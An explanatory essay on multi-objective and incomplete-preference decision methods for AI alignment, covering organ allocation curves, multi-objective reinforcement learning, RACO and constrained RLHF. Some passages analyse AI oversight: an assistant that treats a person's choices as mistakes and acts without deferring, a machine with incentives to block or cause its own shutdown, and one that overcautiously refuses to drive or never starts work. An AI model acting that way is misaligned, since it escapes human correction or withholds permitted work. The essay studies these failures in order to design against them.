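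The economist Truman Bewley applied the same idea to beliefs, with a set of probabilities in place of a set of utility functions. On his account, X ≽ Y when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every probability in the set. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60% and cannot narrow it down. A ticket that pays 10 units of utility if it rains has an expected utility between 4 and 6. She can rank it above a certain 3 and below a certain 7, but she cannot rank it against a certain 5 or 5.5. A weather forecast might let her rank these options, but it would not tell her how to weigh comfort against cost.

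### Choosing without a best option

When an ordering has gaps, there may be no option that is at least as good as all the others, so "choose the best" no longer works as a rule. Amartya Sen's alternative, maximality, permits any option unless another available option is better. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one function in the set.

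The two rules give different results for B in the table of four options. When applied to the set of all weighted sums, with every weight from 0 to 1, both rules exclude D, which is worse than B. Maximality permits A, B and C, since no available option is better than any of them. A is best when the weight on objective 1 is at least 0.5, and C is best when it is at most 0.5. No weight makes B best, as the previous section showed, so E-admissibility permits A and C but not B.

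A supporter of Levi's rule can point out that no weighting makes B better than both A and C. A supporter of Sen's rule can reply that someone who picks B never claimed to have a weighting, and that no available option is better than B. Whether the two rules disagree about B depends partly on her other options and on what the scores mean. If only average scores matter and she may toss a coin between A and C, the toss dominates B, so both rules exclude B. If a score of 4 is instead worth a utility of 6, as in the earlier example, B is best for weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so both rules permit it.

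Levi's rule is also unusual in that it cannot be applied just by comparing options in pairs. If C were unavailable, B would be best for any weight below 0.4. If A were unavailable, B would be best for any weight above 0.6. So the rule permits B when only one of A and C is available, but not when both are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that both rules still pass a basic test of consistency. If a chooser narrows down one group of options first and then compares the survivors with the rest, she ends up with the same shortlist as if she had considered everything at once.

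A decision-maker who narrows her options to a shortlist of two or three still needs some other way to choose among them, such as habit, whim or a coin toss. According to Benavoli and colleagues, two-stage procedures of this kind explain a variety of observed human behaviour.

### What forced choices hide

Gaps in a person's preferences are difficult to observe because, when she has to choose, she will pick an option even if she hasn't ranked them. If she picks A over C, an observer can't tell whether she preferred A, found the two equal or had no ranking. Repeating the question helps only a little, since someone who picks A on Monday and C on Tuesday may just be careless.

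The same difficulty affects language models' training data, because the people who compare responses usually have to mark one as better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the usual reward and utility functions for assuming that preferences are complete. They suggest representing preferences with vectors or intervals of utilities instead.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices can make a rational person look as if she makes random mistakes. In their model, she has two utility functions. When she has to choose between options that they rank differently, she settles on a weight w for the first function and picks the option with the higher weighted sum. She never states this weight, even to herself, so she is unlikely to use exactly the same one every time. The model treats w as a random draw, made afresh for each choice, with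 an average of t and a small standard deviation τ. The proof then takes a few steps:

1. Let d₁ be the advantage of x over y on the first utility function and d₂ its advantage on the second. An advantage is negative if y does better.
2. She picks x when wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂ is above zero.
3. On average, this sum equals td₁ + (1 − t)d₂. Its standard deviation is τ|d₁ − d₂|, because d₁ − d₂ is the amount by which the sum changes when w rises by 1.
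4. If w roughly follows a bell curve, the probability that she picks x is about Φ((td₁ + (1 − t)d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is one half at 0 and close to 1 for large positive numbers.

A standard model of human error gives a formula of the same form. In that model, a person has one utility function, but random noise disturbs every comparison, so she sometimes picks the worse option. A system that learns from the choices of someone with two utility functions will therefore model her as having a single one, a weighted sum with weight t, and often choosing wrongly. The noise is unusual only in that it grows when her two utility functions conflict.

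For the options in the table, suppose her weight on objective 1 averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks A over C when the weight is above 0.5, or about 69% of the time. She picks A+ over C when the weight is above 0.47, or about 78% of the time. She always picks A+ over A. The common kind of reward model, which gives each option one score and turns the difference between scores into a probability, cannot reproduce this pattern. If it gives A+ a 99% chance of beating A, and A a 69% chance of beating C, it must give A+ more than a 99% chance of beating C. Her actual rate is about 78%, so her small-improvement pattern appears as a prediction error.

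Benavoli and colleagues also connect forced choices with human control of machines. They consider an AI assistant whose only aim is to satisfy one person's preferences. It can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to her and let her either approve the plan or switch the assistant off. If she never makes mistakes, deferring always leads to the option she values more. But suppose the assistant is certain that the plan is worth 6 to her and doing nothing is worth 5, and expects her to reject the plan by mistake one time in five. Deferring is then worth only 5.8 on average, so the assistant does better by acting without asking. An assistant that is certain of her utilities and treats her forced choices as mistakes will never defer. In 1,000 simulations of assistants that learned from 30 noisy preferences each, those that kept a single best estimate and ignored their uncertainty never deferred.

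If the person can answer that two options are incomparable, the assistant can learn both of her utility functions. Deferring to a rational person is then provably never worse than another available action. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current methods of collecting preference data are "flawed from the start".

That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. An assistant that remains uncertain about a person's utilities may still do best by deferring to her, even if she seems to make mistakes. When the assistant's payoffs are vectors, deferring may also be incomparable with going ahead, so the result permits deferring but doesn't require it. The model also assumes that the person's weight keeps changing. Someone who always resolves conflicts the same way, for example by picking the shorter response, would make consistent choices. A system would then detect no mistakes and would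 learn a ranking that she doesn't have.

An "incomparable" button would help, but people might press it for different reasons. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a conflict between two utility functions from a difference too small to notice, and either can leave a person unable to choose. Developers could try to separate these cases by clearly improving one response and asking the person to compare it with the other again. If she now prefers the improved response, the original two were probably equal or nearly so. If she still has no preference, they are more likely to be incomparable.

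A program can learn from such answers, at least on a small scale. In one simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, an artificial chooser had two hidden utility functions and could select more than one option at a time. A learning program recovered both functions from 100 of the chooser's choices, except for differences that would not affect any choice.

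## The case for finding the Pareto frontier and choosing afterwards

A decision maker can wait to weigh her objectives until she knows what she can achieve. On this view, a machine should search the options and remove the dominated ones. A person or committee accountable for the decision should then choose from the remaining options, which form the Pareto frontier.

Removing dominated options is hard to object to. People who disagree about how much money safety is worth will all prefer an option that is both safer and cheaper, and so will someone who hasn't settled on any weights. People also see finished plans before they commit to one, which many find easier than stating weights in the abstract.

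### Donated livers

In the United States, sending a donated liver further lets it reach a sicker patient and makes patients' chances depend less on where they live. But longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated this trade-off using national records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011, averaging 20 runs for each policy.

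The policies came from seven schemes. Some schemes divided the country into districts, and others drew circles around the donor's hospital and gave priority to patients inside them. Another scheme, continuous scoring, puts the most urgent cases first and ranks everyone else in the country by a formula:

score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor's hospital

The usual measure of urgency is the MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40 and rises with a patient's risk of dying soon. Suppose a patient with a score of 35 is 400 miles away and a patient with a score of 30 is 50 miles away. If λ is 0, distance doesn't count, and the sicker patient gets the first offer. If λ is 0.01, their totals are 31 and 29.5, so the sicker patient still gets it. If λ is 0.02, their totals are 27 and 29, so the nearer patient gets it instead.

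Each value of λ gives a complete rule for ranking patients, but the researchers did not say which to adopt. According to Wang, they simulated hundreds of configurations and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance organs travelled, and the number of transplants that went to patients at each level of severity. They plotted these outcomes as trade-off curves to show which policies were dominated, and left policy makers to choose among the others. They also simulated the policy then in force, which used 11 districts, for comparison.

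### From a curve to a policy

An overlapping team, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, went further with lungs in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, working with the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system. The new lung policy ranks patients by a weighted sum of six components, including urgency, expected survival after a transplant, and "placement efficiency", which falls the further the organ has to travel. The team drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, simulated each set 20 times and recorded 47 outcomes. They fitted simpler formulas to predict the outcomes from the weights, because the simulator was too slow to search directly.

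To trace a curve, they found the weights that minimised deaths on the waiting list while keeping the median transport distance under a cap, then moved the cap and solved the problem again. This method can find option B in the table of four options, even though no weighted sum of the two scores selects it. B has the highest score on objective 1 among the options that score at least 4 on objective 2. Weighted sums can miss options in organ allocation too. *An Exact Method for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in the Liver Allocation Hierarchy* describes the frontier between patient survival and geographical equity as "generally nonconcave", so it can have dents like the one where B lies.

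The curve for lungs flattened when placement efficiency had about 10% of the total weight, at a median distance of about 175 nautical miles. Sending organs further than that prevented few additional deaths. An OPTN committee proposed the 10% weight, the public commented on it, and OPTN's board approved it in December 2021. The policy took effect on 9 March 2023. Simulations in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* projected that deaths on the waiting list would fall by about 20%, or 62 a year. An independent simulation by the national transplant registry projected a fall of 40%, or 87 a year.

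The curves let the committee argue about deaths and miles. Without them, according to Papalexopoulos and colleagues, it would have had to debate weights for quantities in different units with little idea of how the weights would affect the outcome. In *Multi-Objective Optimization for Public Policy*, Papalexopoulos (2022) stresses that such tools should help people with no technical training take part.

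The process also left a known body responsible for the choice, and others have since made it reconsider. In July 2025, OPTN (2025) reported that its federal overseer, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), had told it to pause work on extending this kind of policy to other organs. In November 2025, the board changed the lung policy by emergency action after HRSA issued a directive about inequities in allocation (OPTN, 2026). HRSA says the changes are now in effect. Defenders of choosing afterwards can count this as accountability, but it also suggests that plotting the trade-offs and consulting widely did not settle what was fair.

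### Learning a set of policies

Multi-objective reinforcement learning applies the same idea to machines that learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. Its return, the discounted total of these rewards, is also a vector. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two approaches. If the designers know a utility function that turns each return vector into a number, the agent can learn the one policy that scores best on it. If they don't know the function, or expect it to change, the agent can learn a set of policies and let somebody choose among them later.

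The utility function has to apply to the whole return, not to each step. Suppose utility is the lower of the two scores, and an agent earns (3, 0) on one step and (0, 3) on the next. Each step has a utility of 0. Ignoring discounting, the total is (3, 3), which has a utility of 3.

The simplest way to compute a set is to train on one weighted sum after another. For two objectives, the procedure can choose its own weights:

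1. Train one policy with all the weight on objective 1 and another with all the weight on objective 2. Suppose they score (10, 0) and (0, 10).
2. Find the weight at which the two policies tie, which is 0.5. Both total 5.
3. Train a policy with that weight. If its total is no higher than 5, stop. If it scores (6, 6), its total is 6, so add it to the set.
4. Find the weights at which the new policy ties with its neighbours, which are 0.4 and 0.6, and train again at each.
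5. Continue until no tie produces an improvement.

Checking the ties is enough because each policy's total changes linearly with the weight. If a new policy beats the known ones anywhere between two weights already checked, it must also beat them at the tie between those weights.

This procedure still misses policies like B. An agent can find them by keeping a list of undominated return vectors for each state and working backwards. Suppose that from some state it can still earn (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 3). It keeps all three, because none dominates another. If an earlier action earns (1, 0) and leads to that state, the possible totals are (4, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3). If the only other action leads to a total of (2, 0), the agent deletes (2, 0), because (2, 1) dominates it. It keeps (2, 1), although for any choice of weights either (4, 0) or (1, 3) has a higher weighted sum. However, these lists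 can grow very quickly as the task gets longer.

### Which average?

A policy's return usually varies from one run to the next, so designers also have to decide when to apply the utility function. They can average the returns and take the utility of the average, or take the utility of each return and average the utilities. The two methods give the same result when utility is a weighted sum but can give different results otherwise.

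If utility is again the lower of the two scores, the two methods rank option B and a fair coin toss between A and C differently. B has a utility of 4 under both methods, while the toss has 5 under the first and 0 under the second.

The first method suits a policy that will allocate thousands of organs, if the total effect is what matters, while the second suits a patient who will undergo one treatment. The second method also makes learning harder, because the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. For example, an agent with 10 on objective 1 and 0 on objective 2 can raise its lower score only by pursuing objective 2.

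The choice of method even affects which options the machine may safely remove. If the toss is available, a frontier of average returns excludes B, so someone who cares about the result of each run would lose her favourite option before being consulted. Filtering the options therefore requires some assumptions about what people want, although far fewer than a weighted sum requires.

### The case for vector rewards in AI

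Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018) that designers could avoid some of the dangers of a badly specified reward by treating alignment as a problem with several objectives. In a 2022 reply to "Reward is enough", Vamplew and a larger group added that a vector of rewards may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

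The practical case is largely about flexibility. An agent trained on one weighted sum needs retraining when it gets a new user or its user changes her mind, while an agent with a set of policies can switch at once. Vamplew and colleagues describe a 2023 system that selects a policy from its Pareto set and watches how a person reacts. If she seems displeased, it apologises, updates its estimate of her preferences and switches to a policy that fits them better.

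A set of policies can also help when several people have to share one machine. A utility function fixed in advance may represent only average preferences and neglect minorities, so the people affected could instead vote on the available policies. They could also use a formula that favours whoever does worst. For example, if the columns of the table are two people's utilities, we could give the lower one a weight of ⅔ and the higher one a weight of ⅓. A then scores about 3.3 and B scores 4. The square root of the product of the utilities also favours B, by 4 to 0. An advantage of this second formula is that multiplying one person's utilities by a hundred does not change the ranking. Both formulas produce a single number, so someone who defends using a single number could use them too.

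Training a separate language model for every trade-off would take a lot of compute. One shortcut is to fine-tune a copy of the model for each objective, then average the copies' parameters in the proportions a user wants. Another is to train a single model that takes the user's weights for the objectives as an input. Vamplew and colleagues also cite a system that trades off 19 objectives, including honesty and verbosity, but most work in the field handles only two to four.

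### RACO

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method for handling conflicts between objectives during training. It starts from direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred response more probable, relative to the other, than it was under the starting model. With two objectives, the same pair can push the model in opposite directions, for instance when people prefer the longer of two summaries but the developer also wants short ones.

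Suppose a model has only two parameters. The fastest way to improve quality is to move them in the direction (1, 0), and the fastest way to improve conciseness is to move them in the direction (−0.5, 1). If quality has a weight of 0.8 and conciseness 0.2, the weighted sum moves them in the direction (0.7, 0.2). We can estimate the effect of a small step on each objective by multiplying the step's entries by the matching entries of that objective's direction and adding the results. Quality improves by 0.7, but conciseness gets worse by 0.15 (−0.35 + 0.2). Moving in the direction (1, 1) would have improved both.

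RACO builds on an earlier method that considers steps near the weighted step and picks the one whose smallest improvement on any objective is largest. If the new step can differ from the weighted step by up to 40% of the weighted step's length, the method picks about (0.57, 0.46) here, which improves quality by 0.57 and conciseness by 0.18.

Sometimes this correction favours an objective that the user gave little weight, so Chen and colleagues cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight. Suppose the user weights quality at 0.8 and conciseness at 0.2, but the search gives them shares of 0.3 and 0.7. The cap reduces conciseness to 0.2, which changes the proportions from 3:7 to 3:2.

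They prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point at which training settles is Pareto-critical, meaning that no direction of small change improves every objective at once. This is weaker than being on the Pareto frontier, because a very different model might still be better on every objective. The slope of the user's weighted sum is also zero at these points. Ordinary training on a weighted sum aims for such points too, and they are always Pareto-critical, because a direction that improved every objective would also improve the sum. So the theorem shows that the correction still leads to the kind of point ordinary training aims for, but not that it leads to a better one. They also prove that, with two objectives, the caps never weaken the guaranteed improvement in the weighted sum at each step, and sometimes strengthen it.

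The evidence that RACO finds better trade-offs is experimental. One experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In 60% of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so quality and conciseness conflicted. Chen and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters at five settings of the weights and compared RACO with two other methods, including a plain weighted sum. RACO had the best frontier for both models. When quality had a weight of 0.8, all three methods improved the quality of the larger model's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise.

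The results on safety were more mixed. The researchers trained four models to be helpful and harmless, then asked GPT-5.1 to compare their responses with those of models trained with the two rival methods, giving priority to harmlessness. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO won between 47% and 71% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the rival, and three of the eight win rates were below 50%. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, all eight were above 50%.

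These are encouraging results for small models with two objectives, although many of the scores came from other models' judgements, which are proxies. RACO also needs the user's weights before training starts. It gives her a better chance of getting the trade-off she asked for, but she can choose afterwards only if someone trains several models with different weights, as Chen and colleagues did.

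### How fast the frontier fills up

A frontier is less useful when it contains most of the options, and this happens quickly as the number of objectives grows. Suppose 1,000 options have independent random scores on two objectives, with no ties. Sort them from best to worst on objective 1. The option in position k is undominated exactly when it has the highest score on objective 2 among the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of undominated options is therefore 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

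For three objectives, sort the options on the first objective again. The option in position k is undominated if none of those above it beats it on both of the other two. Among the first k options, we expect 1 + ½ + … + 1/k to be undominated on those two, so the chance that the one in position k is among them is that sum divided by k. Adding up these chances gives about 29. The same reasoning extends to more objectives:

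| Objectives | Expected number of undominated options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

A machine could plausibly need ten or more objectives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a machine designed around the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten, and that a machine treating each person's interests as a separate objective could need many more.

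Real scores on different objectives are rarely independent. Fewer options remain after Pareto filtering when those that do well on one objective tend to do well on the others, and more remain when the objectives conflict. If every gain on one objective means a loss on another, the filter removes nothing. Better algorithms can find a large frontier faster but can't make it smaller.

Defenders can reply that nobody has to look at every objective at once. The lung team recorded 47 outcomes, but it plotted deaths against one measure of transport at a time. It constrained some of the others, for example by requiring that differences in transplant rates between blood types not grow. This made the curves readable, but people had to make part of the value judgement before they saw any frontier, when they decided which outcomes to plot and which limits to set. The limits also resemble the minimum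 requirements that the next section defends.

### Small gains and grave losses

The Pareto frontier also doesn't distinguish trivial losses from serious ones. Suppose one transplant policy leads to 400 deaths and a median journey of 175 miles, and another leads to 450 deaths and a median journey of 174 miles. The first does not dominate the second, because its median journey is one mile longer. If no other policy dominates the second, it stays on the frontier despite the 50 extra deaths.

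When the curve has only two axes, it seems right that the committee will see this and reject the second policy. The curve shows how many more deaths come with each extra mile, and the committee can judge whether that is acceptable. This is less reassuring when hundreds of options remain to be compared on ten objectives.

Designers could instead tell the machine to ignore small differences, for example by counting distances within five miles of each other as equal. The first policy would then dominate the second. But, as with the cups of coffee, the tolerance can go wrong when the machine applies it repeatedly. Each policy in a series might have a median journey four miles longer than the one before and one fewer death. Every policy except the last would then count as dominated by the next one, so only the policy with the longest journeys would remain.

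A committee can also look for the point where a curve flattens, as it did at the 10% weight for lungs. That point is a sensible place to start a discussion, but it doesn't settle the choice, because someone who would accept almost any transport cost to prevent a death would go past it.

Someone also has to choose a policy from the frontier. A self-driving car cannot show its passengers a frontier at every moment, so people would have to pick a policy beforehand, much as officials pick a value of λ before a liver arrives. They could not tell from the frontier which of its policies are incomparable, as Wang argues. If a developer sets one policy as the default, most users will get that trade-off without seeing the alternatives.

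## The case for a minimum on every objective

A hospital where infections spread cannot make up for them with short waiting times. Supporters of minimum requirements think many objectives are like this. If an option does badly enough on one of them, we should reject it however well it does on the others. Pareto filtering has no such minimum, so it can keep a transplant policy with 50 extra deaths because the median journey is a mile shorter.

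In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon gave one reason for setting minimums. He argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they decide what would satisfy them and take the first option that does. He called this "satisficing". Someone selling a house, for example, might set a minimum price and accept the first offer that reaches it. A seller with several objectives would set a minimum for each.

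Moral philosophers have a reason for minimums other than saving effort. Many think that people's rights limit what others may do to them, so a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five. Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". A side constraint forbids the surgeon to kill even to prevent two other killings, whereas someone who only wanted to minimize killings would kill. A minimum score works like a side constraint only if the score measures the agent's own actions.

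### Constrained decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A constrained one adds minimum requirements. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give the agent a main reward and N further rewards, each with a floor θᵢ. If vᵢ is the total of reward i that a policy can expect, the agent's problem is to

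maximise v₀, subject to vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every i from 1 to N.

A ceiling reverses the inequality. For a language model, v₀ might measure helpfulness and v₁ harmlessness.

A common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which gives each floor a multiplier μᵢ that is never negative. It combines everything into one expression:

v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + … + μ_N(v_N − θ_N)

Training then alternates between two steps:

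1. Hold the multipliers fixed and adjust the policy to raise the expression.
2. Hold the policy fixed and adjust the multipliers. Each one rises in proportion to the shortfall if the policy violates its floor, and falls in proportion to the surplus, but never below 0, if the policy exceeds it.

The floors don't depend on the policy, so in the first step the policy maximises the weighted sum v₀ + μ₁v₁ + … + μ_Nv_N. Training finds the weights once the designers have chosen the floors.

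Suppose an agent must maximise objective 1 in the table of four options, with a floor of 3 on objective 2. The multiplier μ starts at 0, and each round it rises by a tenth of any shortfall or falls by a tenth of any surplus. Option A (10, 0) has a weighted total of 10 and option C (0, 10) has 10μ, so the agent starts with A. A is 3 short of the floor, so μ rises to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2. C's total is now 12, so the agent switches to C. C is 7 above the floor, so μ falls to 0.5 and the agent goes back to A. In the long run it picks A about 70% of the time and C about 30%, for an average of (7, 3).

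If the agent can randomise and only averages matter, (7, 3) is the best it can do. The multiplier stays close to 1, which is the rate at which raising the floor lowers the best score on objective 1. For example, raising the floor from 3 to 4 would lower that score from 7 to 6.

If the agent must choose one option, the correct choice is B (4, 4), which has the highest score on objective 1 among the options that meet the minimum. But the method never selects B, because adaptive weights can't select an option that no fixed weights select.

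The swings between A and C are also a problem in practice. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods guarantee good results only for the average over a training run, while developers deploy the last model. In the example, the last model would choose either A, which violates the floor, or C, which scores 0 on the main objective. Their method damps the swings by basing each update on a prediction of the next one. They prove that the last model converges to the best policy if training can set the probability of every response directly, and ends up near it if the policy is a neural network. They assume that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin.

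### Four different rules

People often run together four rules that protect weak objectives in different ways.

Hard floors exclude every option that falls short, but choosing among the rest requires a further aim. With floors of 3 on both objectives, B and D (3, 3) remain, and B is better on both. With floors of 5, no option remains, although a fair coin toss between A and C meets both floors on average.

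A lexicographic order needs no minimums, but it protects the top objective completely and leaves the other unprotected. If objective 1 comes first, option A wins with a score of 10 on it, despite scoring 0 on objective 2.

Maximising the worst objective means comparing options by their lowest scores. B ranks first with 4, followed by D with 3, then A and C with 0. Any surplus above an option's lowest score doesn't count. An option with scores of (4, 100) would therefore only tie with B, and (4.1, 4.1) would beat them both. If we instead required a minimum of 3 on each objective, we could choose (4, 100).

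Soft floors penalise a shortfall more than they reward a surplus of the same size. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) converts each score x into ln(x + 1) if it is positive and 1 − e^(−x) if it isn't, then adds the results. If we measure x from a floor of 5 on each objective, B is 1 short on both and totals about −3.4. D totals about −12.8. A and C are each 5 above one floor and 5 below the other, and total about −145.6. The rule therefore picks B, even though no option reaches both floors.

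| Rule | Choice among the four options | Choice if tosses are allowed and only averages count |
|---|---|---|
| Floors of 3, then maximise objective 1 | B | A 70%, C 30% |
| Floors of 5, then maximise objective 1 | None | A 50%, C 50% |
| Lexicographic, objective 1 first | A | A |
| Maximise the worst objective | B | A 50%, C 50% |
| Soft floors of 5 | B | A 50%, C 50% |

The rules are more alike in how they train an agent. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train an agent on the first objective, then on the second while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the level it reached. In effect, the best level found in training becomes a minimum, which Lagrange multipliers enforce. This helps designers who don't know how much safety is possible. However, the agent may still behave unsafely while it is learning, and small tolerances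 add up. If it accepts actions up to 0.1 worse than the best at every step, and each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, it can lose up to 1 in total.

Maximising the worst objective also involves a search over weights. The lower of two scores is the smallest possible weighted average of them, so the agent is in effect playing against an opponent who picks the weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a search for the opponent's weights with training a policy. In the table, the opponent's best choice is equal weights, which limit the agent to a weighted average of 5 and make A and C tie. The trained policy is stochastic and gives equally valuable actions the same probability, so it chooses A and C equally often.

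### Averages and single outcomes

The floors in a constrained decision process apply to expected returns, so good results on an objective can still offset bad results on the same objective. Suppose a developer scores every response for safety and requires an average of at least 0. A model that scores 1 on 99 responses and −99 on the hundredth meets the floor. Helpfulness can't make up for a safety average below 0, but this floor still lets 99 harmless responses offset a very harmful one.

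*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so it meets a minimum of 5 on the average. If the minimum applies to each outcome instead, the gamble fails it half the time. The coin toss between A and C is worse, because it is certain to fall below one of the minimums that it meets on average.

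A floor on every outcome is often too strict when chance plays a part. The developer could instead limit how often responses fall short by scoring each one 1 if it is safe enough and 0 otherwise, then requiring an average of at least 0.999. This is still a floor on an average, so the Lagrangian method can handle it, and the model with one very harmful response in a hundred now fails. But a slightly unsafe response and a disastrous one both score 0. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier work that instead limits the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes.

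### Soft floors in small test worlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas wanted a rule that would avoid large losses on any objective without needing a threshold for each one. Their formula lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another, but the gain needed grows very quickly with the size of the loss. A score of −1 on one objective cancels out a score of about 4.6 on another. A score of −2 cancels out about 594, and a score of −3 about 194 million.

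They tested the formula in four small grid worlds, where an agent had to finish a task and was penalized for disturbing its surroundings. In one, the agent had to deliver two bottles, and on each square it crossed while carrying both, it had a 10% chance of dropping one. In another, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, it could reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be permanently stuck. The researchers compared the soft rule with a plain sum and with an earlier thresholded rule by Vamplew and colleagues, under which the agent must meet a limit on disturbance before progress on the task counts.

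They judged the agents by a separate score that the agents never saw, with deductions for lasting damage. Each agent learned for 5,000 attempts, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the average score during learning, then the score afterwards.

| Task | Soft rule | Thresholded rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5, then 36.0 | 1.8, then 36.0 | 1.5, then 27.4 |
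| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0, then 43.6 | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.8, then 43.7 |
| Doors | 4.4, then 43.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 | −0.5, then 25.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.3, then 4.4 | 10.8, then 40.0 | −15.0, then −4.0 |

The soft rule did better than the thresholded rule during learning in three of the four worlds. Smith and colleagues say the two rules performed equally well after learning, which is true in those three worlds but badly wrong in Sokoban.

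The weakness of the thresholded rule was that an agent holding two breakable bottles sometimes stopped moving, because every step towards its goal risked dropping one and the rule gave the task no weight until the agent had dealt with that risk. The soft rule always gave the task some weight. The agent learned the breakable-bottle task less well when the soft rule's scores were rounded to coarser steps, which supports the idea that smooth feedback helped. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets stuck should ask a person for help.

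The soft rule's weakness was that it was sensitive to units. When the researchers multiplied the disturbance penalty in Sokoban by 10, the soft rule's final score rose from 4.4 to 40.0, the same as the thresholded rule's. Designers who use soft floors therefore still have to choose a scale for each objective. The test worlds were also very simple, with two or three objectives, and the researchers had already tuned the threshold to suit them, so the results give little idea of how either rule would work in a large language model.

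### Putting a shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues defend a lexicographic order for one particular requirement. They want a machine that shuts down when a person tells it to, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown otherwise, and is useful the rest of the time. They argue that no finite reward for obedience can guarantee this:

1. Suppose that the value of being on or off is independent of the value of the task. The machine's utility is then the sum of the two.
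2. If being on always has the higher value, the machine has a reason to block shutdown. If being off does, it has a reason to cause it. So the value has to depend on the instruction, with a bonus for doing whatever the person said.
3. The bonus must be larger than anything the machine could gain by disobeying. If it has one task worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough.
4. If disobeying would let it finish three such tasks, it could gain 30, and the bonus fails. With no limit on the number of tasks, every finite bonus eventually fails.
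5. An infinite bonus makes the machine useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5 and it can no longer tell a good job from a bad one.
6. A pair of numbers solves the problem. The machine compares options by obedience first, and by the value of its tasks only when obedience is equal.

This is a lexicographic order, so it violates the continuity axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

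Step 4 assumes that the total value of the tasks has no limit. If later rewards count for less, it may have a limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, tasks worth at most 10 per step can never total more than 1,000, so a bonus of 1,001 would be enough. The lexicographic order still has the advantage that designers don't have to calculate the limit correctly.

The proof describes preferences that would make a machine obey, but training still has to produce them. Benavoli and colleagues think these preferences would be hard to learn from examples of human choices. For instance, if the data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the machine will learn to favour whichever state people preferred more often. They suggest building in the priority and learning only the value of the tasks.

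A top priority can also stop lower priorities from affecting a decision. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that puts "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues raise this problem and reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer. They add that people can prepare for the consequences of a shutdown, as they do when a qualified pilot stands ready to take over from an autopilot.

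That reply makes shutdown a better candidate than most requirements, but uncertainty can still cause trouble. Suppose the machine could reduce its chance of missing a signal by one in a billion by checking its connection to the shutdown button once more. If obedience comes strictly first, the machine should keep checking and never start work. Designers could tell it to ignore differences below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold, and many ignored risks could add up to a serious one.

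### Choosing the levels

Minimum requirements can be easier to state than weights. A hospital manager may be confident that at most one patient in a thousand should catch an infection, yet have no idea how many extra minutes of waiting would be acceptable to prevent one infection.

A defender of weighted sums can again reply that the manager makes a trade-off whether or not she states it. The Lagrangian method even calculates the trade-off, since the multiplier on a floor measures how much the maximized objective would gain if the floor were lowered slightly. Supporters of floors can welcome this information when the floor is a matter of convenience, because the manager can revise a floor that turns out to hold back the other objective a great deal. They would resist using it for rights. If patients have a right not to be operated on without consent, a high multiplier means that respecting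 the right sacrifices a lot on the other objective, which is no reason to relax it.

The units of a machine's objectives are often unfamiliar. A floor of 0.7 on a reward model's harmlessness score is hard to interpret until somebody has read responses that score 0.6 and 0.8. Smith and colleagues add that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and that setting one for each of many objectives could be difficult. Adding floors also makes it more likely that no option meets them all.

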